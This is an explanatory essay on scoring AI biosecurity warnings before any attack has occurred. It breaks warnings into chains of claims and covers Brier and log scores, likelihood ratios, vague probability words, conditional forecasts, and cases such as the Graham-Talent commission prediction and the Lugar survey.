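# How to score biosecurity warnings about AI when no attack has occurred

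## What a biosecurity warning claims and what it means to score one

A biosecurity warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that AI may help someone cause harm with a disease-causing organism or a biological toxin, usually with advice on what to do. These warnings have become more common since 2023. They come from AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, think tanks, government commissions, university groups such as the Harvard team that wrote *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), and individual experts such as Guerra, who published *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026). People usually judge a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true. No AI-enabled biological catastrophe has happened, but that settles very little about whether the warnings are right.

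In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, called the findings "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was calmer. He told Gounder, for *Anthropic report* (2026), that nobody could tell from the cases whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes the same split among readers, most of whom conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked and there is nothing to worry about.

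Suppose two such people advise the same health minister, and a year passes with no attack. The calm adviser will be tempted to claim vindication. The alarmed one will answer that an attack was never likely in any single year, or that precautions stopped it. The quiet year does not show which of them was right, because it was the most probable outcome on either view. Weber was judging how worrying the research is, and Koblentz was judging what it proves. Neither was forecasting an attack, so their remarks do not contradict each other on that point.

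### The chain of claims

A typical warning packs five claims into a sentence or two:

1. An AI model has some ability in biology.
2. That ability helps a person do real laboratory work.
3. Someone tries to cause harm with that help.
4. The attempt succeeds.
5. Many people suffer.

Each claim assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole warning is the product of the claims' conditional probabilities, and lowering any one of them lowers the result in proportion. People disagree most about the step from a model's ability to laboratory work. The dispute is about what specialists call uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the same person using other tools such as the internet. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies and found that these tested access to information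 and planning. The reviewers knew of no experiment that connected such access to the later steps, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Those models are long out of date. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic admits it can no longer give the assurance it gave for its 2025 models, that they fell well below the level where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Peppin and colleagues' complaint about the missing connection has held up better than their conclusion. In a September 2026 newsletter essay, reposted by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina still lists as unknown how much of the barrier is knowledge, which AI supplies, and how much is hands-on skill, equipment and time.

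Two warnings can agree completely about the final harm and differ on everything before it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes this visible with a six-parameter model of one scenario, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates the risk without further AI progress, and again on the assumption that AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new safeguards. Some of the central estimates are these:

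| Estimate | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates (bachelor's level) able to make a virus in a laboratory | about 1% | about 11% |
| Capable graduates who would try in a given year | about 0.03 per million | about 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | about 20% | about 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | about 1% |

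The rows for spread and deaths are identical across the columns, so a reader who hears only that an attack "could kill millions" cannot tell which column the speaker means. The columns differ about sevenfold in yearly risk. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate tournament forecasts) reviewed the model and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. All of these figures depend heavily on judgement, and Righetti's 90% range for the coached scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year.

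Warnings also differ over who the attacker is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that powerful AI lends intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and that it could also help experts do more harm. Most of the biosecurity specialists interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A laboratory trial in which chatbots fail to help beginners counts against the warning about novices but does not affect the one about a disgruntled virologist.

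For a warning to hold, every claim in at least one chain must be true. Refuting any claim in a chain defeats that chain but not the others. The claims are also not independent. Righetti assumes that easier laboratory work will tempt more people to try, which is why the second row of the table doubles. Even broad agreement among experts may cover only part of the chain. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. That answer covers development, but not how many people would use such a weapon or with what result.

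### The historical record

Few biological attacks have occurred, so there is little history against which to check these claims. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, as the forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people, which according to Transformer is still the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway often appears in the same lists, but it used the nerve agent sarin, so it was a chemical attack. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" biological attacks in history. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 also describes terrorist use of chemical and biological weapons as rare, with limited casualties.

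A few people have attempted biological attacks and fewer have succeeded, but no terrorist attack has caused deaths on the scale of a pandemic. Sceptics find this reassuring, but Batalis argues that with so few cases it is hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what has held attackers back. If it is, AI could change a great deal, but it would change much less if attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year and almost none of them attack anyone.

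As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known biological attack in which AI gave the attacker material help. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its five cases intended harm, and it did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Two recent legal cases come closer to qualifying as such an attack. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reported an October indictment over ricin, a poison from castor beans. The charges concern possession, and the case would bear on warnings about AI only if evidence of AI help emerged. In November, the radio station The Patriot KEIB AM 1150 (2026), in *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, reported a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that the chatbot gave his estranged wife step-by-step details. This is only an allegation, and it concerns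 one intended victim. But if a court accepted it and the poison were a biological toxin, whether the case counted as an "AI-enabled biological attack" would depend on how the scorer had defined the phrase.

### Accuracy, reasoning and usefulness

A warning can be right in three ways. It is accurate if its claim was true. It is well reasoned if the evidence available at the time justified the claim and the confidence behind it. It is useful if acting on it did more good than harm.

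Panjabi gives a case in which all three can be examined. In 2023, while Panjabi was working at the White House, word came that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If this was the start of a pandemic, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once, and Panjabi advised waiting. The team had agreed before the alert that the sign to act on was sustained transmission between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unexpected rise. No pandemic followed, so the advice was accurate, well reasoned and useful. (Panjabi is describing his own decision, and officials write fewer columns about the calls that went badly.)

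Small changes to the story show that good reasoning, accuracy and usefulness don't always occur together. If the virus had been spreading beyond the reach of those emergency rooms, the reasoning would have been just as good, but the judgement would have been false and the delay harmful. A colleague who said "wait" on the grounds that these alerts never come to anything would have been accurate and, that time, useful. The reasoning would still have been bad, and it would have led to the same advice on the first day of a real pandemic. Another colleague who insisted that the pandemic had begun and pushed through an order for vaccine would have been wrong, but could still have done some good if the doses had been used in a later outbreak.

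A warning's reasoning, accuracy and usefulness can be judged at different times. A critic can examine the reasoning on the day the warning appears. Accuracy can be judged only after the event occurs or the deadline passes, and judging usefulness requires a comparison with what would have happened had nobody listened. The same applies to reassurances. Peppin and colleagues limited their 2024 conclusion to the models and studies of the time, so later improvements in models do not show that they reasoned badly.

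### Scoring a probability

Accuracy is simple to judge when a forecaster says yes or no. Most careful people give a probability, and a probability needs a different kind of marking. Suppose the minister's alarmed adviser puts the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack in the coming year at 5%, and the calm one at 0.5%. (Both numbers are invented.)

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 50 events and five of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if 15 happen, the forecasts were too low. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so one question over one year is not enough. Someone who gives only 0.5% forecasts would need about 200 of them before expecting a single event.

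The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. After a year without an attack, the alarmed adviser, who said 5%, scores 0.05² = 0.0025, and the calm one, who said 0.5%, scores 0.005² = 0.000025. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

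A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That forecast's score is the same whatever counts as such an attack.

The log score is the logarithm (here, the natural logarithm) of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so scores closer to zero are better. The two advisers' scores are as follows.

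| | No attack: Brier | No attack: log | Attack: Brier | Attack: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed adviser (5%) | 0.0025 | −0.05 | 0.90 | −3.00 |
| Calm adviser (0.5%) | 0.000025 | −0.005 | 0.99 | −5.30 |

The choice of score matters when events are rare. If an attack happens, the advisers' Brier scores are close together, 0.90 and 0.99, although one adviser rated the attack ten times as likely as the other did. Their log scores are far apart. But the log score is severe: a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

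Under either score, the calm adviser does better after a year without an attack, even if the alarmed adviser's estimate was exactly right. If the real risk were 5% a year, the calm adviser would score better in 19 years out of 20, on average.

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if one claim is true than if a rival claim is true. A year without an attack has probability 0.95 on the alarmed view and 0.995 on the calm one, which gives a ratio of about 0.955. A minister who began the year thinking the two advisers equally likely to be right should end it thinking the alarmed one has about a 49% chance of being right. An attack would have had a ratio of 10 and raised that chance to about 91%.

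The same calculation works for any observation to which the two advisers gave different probabilities, and observations that test the earlier claims in the chain are more useful than whether an attack occurs. Panjabi, for example, is watching for evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to get past experimental problems that used to need expert judgement. Suppose the alarmed adviser gives such evidence a 40% chance of coming to light within the year and the calm one gives it 10%. If it does, the ratio is 4 in the alarmed adviser's favour. If it does not, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the minister's confidence in the alarmed adviser should drop from 50% to 40%, compared with a one-point drop after a year without an attack.

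## Turning vague and conditional warnings into testable claims

A Brier score needs a probability, an outcome and a date, and most warnings about AI and biology lack at least one of them. Typical warnings are that AI "could" help someone build a weapon, that the risk is "substantial", or that the danger will arrive "within years". Scoring such a warning requires first deciding what these words mean, and readers interpret them very differently.

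### What readers take the words to mean

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that in 1951 he and his fellow members of a board of American intelligence officials agreed that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had approved the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

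Kent proposed a short scale in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of several points. Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could honestly estimate, and wanted it used without modifiers. Colleagues resisted, and some laughed. Kent suspected that vague phrases survive because they sound definite without making the writer responsible for a definite claim.

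Kent also noticed that "could" can mean either that an event is possible or that somebody has a capability. An analyst might use the second sense to write that the Soviets could develop a certain radar, with no evidence that they are doing so. Warnings about AI have the same ambiguity. "A chatbot could help a novice make a virus" may describe what the chatbot can do, which researchers can test now, or it may be a forecast that some novice will make a virus with its help, which they cannot test now.

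In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about what words like "probably" and "could" mean. Wark counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met this threshold, but "could", "might", "possibly" and "serious possibility" did not. More than a third of respondents thought "substantial", applied to a portion of something, had no measurable size. "Next few years" meant two to three years to some people and two to five to others. Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony was more exact, with a horizon of two to three years. The policy officers also tended to read lower probabilities into the words than the analysts did, so an official may hear a milder warning than the expert meant to give.

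Later experiments with the public gave similar results. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz by Adam Kucharski (Thimons 2026, *Tidy Tuesday*). Their answers split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a forum post, describes a forecasting workshop where participants read "fair chance" as anything from 15% to 75%.

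An official scale of probability words does little good if readers have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With the words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words, but a link to a table or a pop-up note made little difference. A warning that uses a word like "unlikely" should therefore include the number next to it.

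Vagueness also protects the author. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, pointed out to Big Think that a pundit who says something "could" happen can take credit if it does and say it was only a possibility if it doesn't. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that pundits leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. Their vagueness need not be cynical. A virologist who writes "could" may have no idea of the odds, and Kent would have approved of the restraint, but the virologist can't later claim to have predicted anything.

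### The Graham-Talent prediction

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, made a prediction that included a probability and a deadline, which pundits often leave out. In *World at Risk* (2008), the commission judged it "more likely than not" that someone would use a weapon of mass destruction in a terrorist attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". It added that terrorists were more likely to be able to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

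The deadline is clear, but the probability could be anything above 50%. Few people would use the phrase for 95%, and respondents in Wark's survey took the similar phrase "better than even chance" to mean 50% to 70%, so 60% is a fair reading.

The event is defined much less clearly. Congress had asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the commission chose to cover only biological and nuclear ones, so it is unclear whether a chemical attack would count. There is also no minimum number of casualties. The comparison between biological and nuclear weapons is weaker than it sounds, since it would hold even if the chances were 2% and 1%.

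The wording also changed in public statements. Government Technology quoted Graham at the launch as saying that an attack was "likely", which is about 75% on Kent's scale. A week or so later, Graham repeated the prediction to a Senate committee without the "unless". Anyone scoring the commission should use the sentence in its report, but the public probably remembers the simpler and stronger version.

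The "unless" clause causes the most trouble, because the sentence contains no measure of decisive action. Anyone defending the prediction can wait for the outcome and then decide whether the world acted decisively:

| What happened by the end of 2013 | What a defender can say |
|---|---|
| Attack, after little action | The prediction came true. |
| Attack, after a lot of action | The action was not decisive or urgent enough. |
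| No attack, after a lot of action | The action prevented it. |
| No attack, after little action | The odds were only a little better than even. |

Strictly, the prediction covers only the two rows with little action, and a defender who admits this has made a respectable claim. The third row may even be true, since warnings can lead people to prevent the predicted attack. But a defender can't fairly choose the row after seeing whether there was an attack.

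There is some independent evidence about which rows apply. In a report card of January 2010, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) said that the risk had continued to grow. It gave the US government an F, defined as no attention or action taken, for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. So by the commission's own account, decisive action had not happened about a quarter of the way to the deadline. The grade doesn't quite settle the matter, because it covered one government rather than the world community, and response more than prevention, where the report card acknowledged progress. Graham and Talent also allowed that "fortuitous circumstances" might lower the risk, for example if an attack went ahead but failed. The 2008 sentence did not include this second exception.

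Henry Sokolski, one of the commission's nine members, criticised the prediction within weeks. Sokolski had signed the report, and the Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski agreed that biological terrorism was more likely than nuclear terrorism, but complained that the commission had paid too much attention to terrorists and too little to the spread of nuclear weapons among states. In an interview for the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Sokolski said the prediction depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people, an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack, or nothing at all.

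Graham answered that small attacks matter too, since the 2001 anthrax letters killed few people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. That justifies concern about small attacks, but it partly concedes Sokolski's point, because we can't infer the odds of a catastrophe from the odds of another letter. Graham also replied to the charge of alarmism in the hearing record *World at Risk* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2010), noting that the Director of National Intelligence had just made almost the same assessment. If Sokolski was right that the prediction came from a government estimate, the two assessments may be one piece of evidence counted twice. Talent said at the same hearing that the five-year limit was partly meant to convey urgency, so it looks less like the result of a calculation.

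No terrorist is publicly known to have killed anyone with a biological or nuclear weapon in those five years. But in April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator. The letters killed nobody, and he sent them to frame a personal rival. If they count as a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction, a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. If they don't, it gets 0.36, which is worse. Even then, the outcome is only mild evidence against the commission's forecast. A reader who began undecided between that forecast and a competing forecast of 5% would end up about 30% confident in the commission's.

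Earlier warnings were worded this way too. *Terror predictions* (Mueller, 2012) lists a 1995 warning by Graham Allison, later one of the commissioners, of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out, "in the absence of a determined program of action". In 2004 Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not "on the current path". Neither attack came. Mueller is a sceptic who collected striking quotations, so the list can't show how often such forecasts fail. But repeated forecasts of the same kind by one person are easier to judge than a single forecast.

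### A procedure for rewriting

Most of these difficulties would not have arisen if someone had specified seven things in advance: the event, the threshold for counting it, the deadline, the actor, the condition (if any), the probability, and what would count against the claim. If nobody can describe an observation that would lower confidence in the claim, one of the other six is still too vague.

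The expert survey that Bettelheim and Owens reported provides a sentence to practise on: AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. One possible rewriting goes like this:

| Element | What the experts agreed to | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Developing a bioweapon" | Someone makes a biological agent or toxin with the intention of harming people, and has help from an AI model |
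| Threshold | "Meaningfully" | Investigators or a court conclude that the AI's help got the person past a step at which they had failed or would probably have failed |
| Deadline | Now, or within two to three years | The act occurs by the end of 2029, and the finding is public by the end of 2031 |
| Actor | "Someone" | A person or group not working for a government |
| Condition | None stated | None; the forecast stands whatever safeguards developers adopt |
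| Probability | None | Each expert's own figure |
| Against the claim | Nothing stated | No such finding by the end of 2031, weighted by the probability given |

The two-year gap between act and finding allows for slow investigations and trials. The survey's 70% is the share of experts who agreed, so it doesn't belong in the probability row. All of them might give the rewritten event a 5% chance.

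A good rewriting may also split one warning into two claims with separate tests, one that the risk has risen and another that the event will happen. The first can be true without the second. Most people would call the sevenfold increase in Righetti's model meaningful, but even at the higher rate of about 1% a year, there is a 97% chance of no such epidemic in three years. An expert who meant only that the risk had risen should therefore reject the table above and propose a different test, such as a trial that measures uplift.

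### Whose claim is it?

An author may fairly object that this attributes claims to them that they didn't make. If a critic interprets "serious possibility" as 80% and then marks the warning wrong, the critic has refuted only their own number.

The simplest solution is to ask the author what probability they meant, as the State Department official asked Kent. The question has to come before the outcome is known, because an author who knows that nothing happened is likely to remember having meant a low probability. If the author can't or won't answer, a scorer can try a range of probabilities and check whether the verdict changes. The Soviet bloc did not attack Yugoslavia in 1951. At 20%, the lowest board member's figure, "serious possibility" gets a good Brier score of 0.04. At Kent's own 65% it gets 0.42, and at 80% it gets a very poor 0.64. With a spread that wide, the estimate can't be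 scored. The Graham-Talent prediction is easier to score, because any reading of the probability between 51% and 70% gives a score between 0.26 and 0.49 if the ricin letters don't count.

The range should come from human readers who don't know the outcome. Fortune (2026) carried an article by researchers who had compared how people and AI language models turn words like "likely" into percentages. A model might use "likely" for 80% where a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. If the event doesn't happen, the 65% reading scores 0.42 and the 80% reading scores 0.64.

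Some authors will reply that they can't honestly give a number. They may be right, and in that case the proper word is Kent's "possible," with no modifier. The warning can still be well reasoned and useful, but its author can claim only to have been right that the event was possible.

### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

The standard way to score a conditional forecast is to treat it like any other forecast if the condition occurs. Otherwise, the forecast is void and counts neither for nor against the forecaster. In a 2025 survey, biosecurity experts made forecasts of this type, stating the risk they would expect if AI reached certain abilities.

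Voiding a forecast when its condition doesn't occur gives the forecaster no reason to misreport. Let *c* be the chance that the condition occurs and *q* the forecaster's real probability for the event if it does. A forecaster who states *p* expects a score of *c*[(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)], which is the earlier formula multiplied by *c* and is still smallest when *p* equals *q*. This works only if the condition is clear enough for a neutral person to judge whether it occurred, and the forecaster can't influence that ruling.

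There is a subtler difficulty, which is the difference between "if we see X" and "if we bring about X". Imagine that in 20 worlds out of 100 attackers are plotting seriously, and in the other 80 they are not. Governments, who have some idea of which world they are in, take strong precautions in 16 of the 20 dangerous worlds and in 8 of the 80 calm ones. Without precautions the chance of an attack is 10% in a dangerous world and 1% in a calm one. Precautions halve both. (All the numbers are invented.)

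| | Governments take precautions | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if we see this | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of attack if we bring this about in every world | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Precautions look harmful in the top row because governments mostly take them when danger is near. The bottom row shows them reducing the danger, as intended. Scoring by voiding tests the top row, since it uses only cases where the condition happened to occur. A minister deciding whether to act needs the bottom row, and so does anyone who warns of disaster "unless" the world acts. The two rows agree only if governments choose precautions independently of the level of danger, for example at random.

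Epidemiologists have tried scoring conditional projections on a large scale. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of modelling teams, published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, for instance high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less contagious variant, and four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) later assessed the teams' performance in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*.

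They separated errors that arose because a scenario didn't match what happened from errors a model made even though its scenario did match. To isolate the model errors, they excluded every week after a variant not anticipated in the scenarios came to account for more than half of national infections. Such variants arrived 22 weeks into a round on average. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and variant properties, which left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

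In those weeks the combined projection beat a naive model, which assumed that current levels would continue, by 39% to 58% depending on the measure. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which used newer data. Its 95% ranges were overconfident, containing the true figure only about 79% of the time, but the typical single model's ranges contained it only about 40% of the time.

The scenarios selected as closest to reality should have scored best if the selection was right and the models were well calibrated. They did in 57% of comparisons. In the rest, the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues warn that choosing the relevant scenarios after the event may "tip the scales" in the projections' favour. For some conditions, such as compliance with distancing rules, they found no adequate data, so they treated all the scenarios as realistic.

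The rule about variants is the part worth copying because it uses measurements of the virus, not the accuracy of the projections, to determine when a scenario has stopped applying. The Graham-Talent commission could have done something similar. Its 2010 report card graded the government on 17 items, and a condition such as "unless at least 12 of these reach a B by the end of 2011" would have been crude, but anyone could have checked it. The commission would still have had much less data than the Hub, whose modellers had weekly figures from every state, because it could check its warning against only one outcome at one deadline.

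The Hub's projections for the Delta variant in 2021 were among its worst, missing the timing and size of the wave, yet Howerton and colleagues consider them an important warning that cases would surge again. They did not test whether the Hub correctly estimated how much difference an intervention would make, although officials used its projections when deciding whom to offer booster vaccines. Such a test would have required comparing the actual epidemic with a hypothetical one.

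## What years without an attack can show

Forecasts of biological catastrophe can be scored against about one observation a year, and so far every year has passed without a catastrophe. The value of these observations depends on how high the competing forecasts were. A run of quiet years counts heavily against a forecast of 20% a year but hardly at all against a forecast of 1%.

### The arithmetic of quiet years

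Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. These are the median expert's estimates for a human-caused epidemic in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the higher one on the assumption that AI models reached certain abilities. The first forecaster gives a year without a catastrophe a probability of 0.997 and the second gives it 0.985, so each such year raises the odds in favour of the first by a factor of about 1.012. Over ten such years, the factors multiply to about 1.13. Someone who began the decade thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would end it 53% confident in the lower one.

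If the lower forecast is *a* and the higher is *b*, the ratio in favour of the lower forecast after *n* quiet years is ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ. For small risks this is close to e raised to the power *n*(*b* − *a*), so reaching a ratio of *R* takes about ln *R*/(*b* − *a*) years. Here *b* − *a* is 0.012, so an undecided minister would need about 90 quiet years to become 75% confident in the lower forecast (a ratio of 3) and about 250 to become 95% confident (a ratio of 20). One catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by a ratio of 5 and cancel about 130 quiet years.

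The waiting time depends on the difference between the forecasts, and hardly at all on how many times larger one is than the other. Forecasts of 0.01% and 0.3% a year differ thirtyfold, but it takes nearly 380 years without an attack to reach a likelihood ratio of 3 between them. The table compares several higher forecasts with 0.3% a year.

| Higher forecast (per year) | Ratio after ten quiet years | Quiet years for a ratio of 3 | Quiet years for a ratio of 20 |
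|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.13 | 91 | 247 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 23 | 62 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 11 | 29 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Dividing the record into shorter periods doesn't add evidence. A forecast of 1.5% a year is about 0.125% a month, so twelve months without an attack provide the same evidence as one such year. Counting each country separately doesn't add evidence either, for the same reason.

Even these waiting times are too short for warnings about AI, because the formula assumes a constant risk and people who warn about AI usually think the risk is rising. Years without an attack in the 1990s are therefore no evidence against their warnings, and recent ones are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Suppose a forecaster said in 2023 that the yearly risk would climb evenly from 0.3% that year to 1.5% in 2028. Four years without an attack, 2023 to 2026, would be only 1.015 times as likely if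 the risk had stayed at 0.3% as under this forecast.

The formula also assumes that people notice attacks. Panellists at a 2026 conference covered by the Pandora Report (2026) pointed out that an attack may have gone undetected, particularly where the origin of an outbreak is unknown. Investigators took about a year to establish that the 1984 salad-bar poisonings were deliberate. If people recognised only half of man-made catastrophes as man-made, the 90 years would become about 180. If a forecast covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, scorers can't agree that the past ten years passed without such a catastrophe, because the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.

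Whether the record shows zero events depends on which events are counted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern attacks at "effectively zero". Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, counts four significant episodes involving non-state attackers: the salad bar poisonings, failed efforts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and by Al Qaeda, and the anthrax letters of 2001. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) finds that terrorists have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality since the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) counts 18 cases in which states used or may have used biological weapons between 1915 and 2000. Dividing 18 by 85 years gives a chance of about 20% a year, though the paper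 notes that most cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and involved countries that have since ended their programmes.

Years without an attack set an upper limit on the risk. About 25 years have passed since the anthrax letters without a deadlier biological attack by terrorists. If the risk of one had been 11% every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been about one in twenty. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with risks much above 10% a year, but it can't be used to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

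### Forecasts high enough to test

Some experts have given probabilities high enough for years without an attack to test. In late 2004 and early 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The average answer was 19.7% for the next five years and 32.6% for the next ten. The medians were lower, 10% and 20%, because a minority gave very high figures. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question, four put the risk at 97% or more and three put it below 4%.

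In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory report, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) compared the survey answers with what happened afterward. They counted no such attack since 2005, nor any of the nuclear, chemical or radiological attacks the survey also asked about. They then tried three calculations.

The simplest uses the binomial distribution. If an expert gives an attack within five years a probability *p*, then the probability of *k* quiet five-year periods in a row is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *k*. Booker and colleagues worked this out for the middle of each band of answers. Some of their results are these:

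| Expert's five-year forecast | Chance of five quiet years | Chance of twenty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Twenty years without an attack favour the expert who said 5% over the one who said 55% by a ratio of 20. Reaching the same ratio between yearly forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% would take about 250 years without an attack. Booker and colleagues conclude that if the experts had been good predictors, the vast majority would have given forecasts below 10%. But the ratio of 20 assumes that the experts would have kept giving the same forecasts throughout the twenty years. Lugar asked them only about the next five and ten years, and someone who said 55% in 2005 might not have said it again in 2015.

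The second calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing no events when the average rate is known. Booker and colleagues treated the average answer as a rate of 0.197 attacks per five years. The chance of no attack in three such periods is then e^−0.591, or 0.55 (their table prints 0.53). The ten-year answers give a chance of 0.72 for a single ten-year period. The five-year results are near one half for all four kinds of weapon, which Booker and colleagues describe as no better than flipping a coin.

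That is too harsh. If the average forecast was exactly right, fifteen years without an attack had a probability of 0.55, slightly better than even. A rival forecaster who had said 0.3% a year would have given those years a probability of 0.96. That is about 1.7 times as high, which is modest evidence against the average expert. Booker and colleagues also say that the experts' ten-year estimates were too low given their five-year ones. On the biological question, however, the two match almost exactly, since a rate of 0.197 per five years implies a 33% chance of at least one attack in ten years, and the experts said 32.6%.

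The third calculation is Bayesian and adjusts the spread of the experts' answers for the absence of attacks. Booker and colleagues did this only for the two nuclear questions, and only as an illustration, because they doubt that the survey is a good enough starting point. The average five-year estimate fell from 16.4% to 12.8%, and the ten-year one from 29.2% to 23.2%. The same proportional cut would lower the biological averages to about 15% and 26%, so someone who trusted these experts in 2005 would still have had reason to worry after years without an attack.

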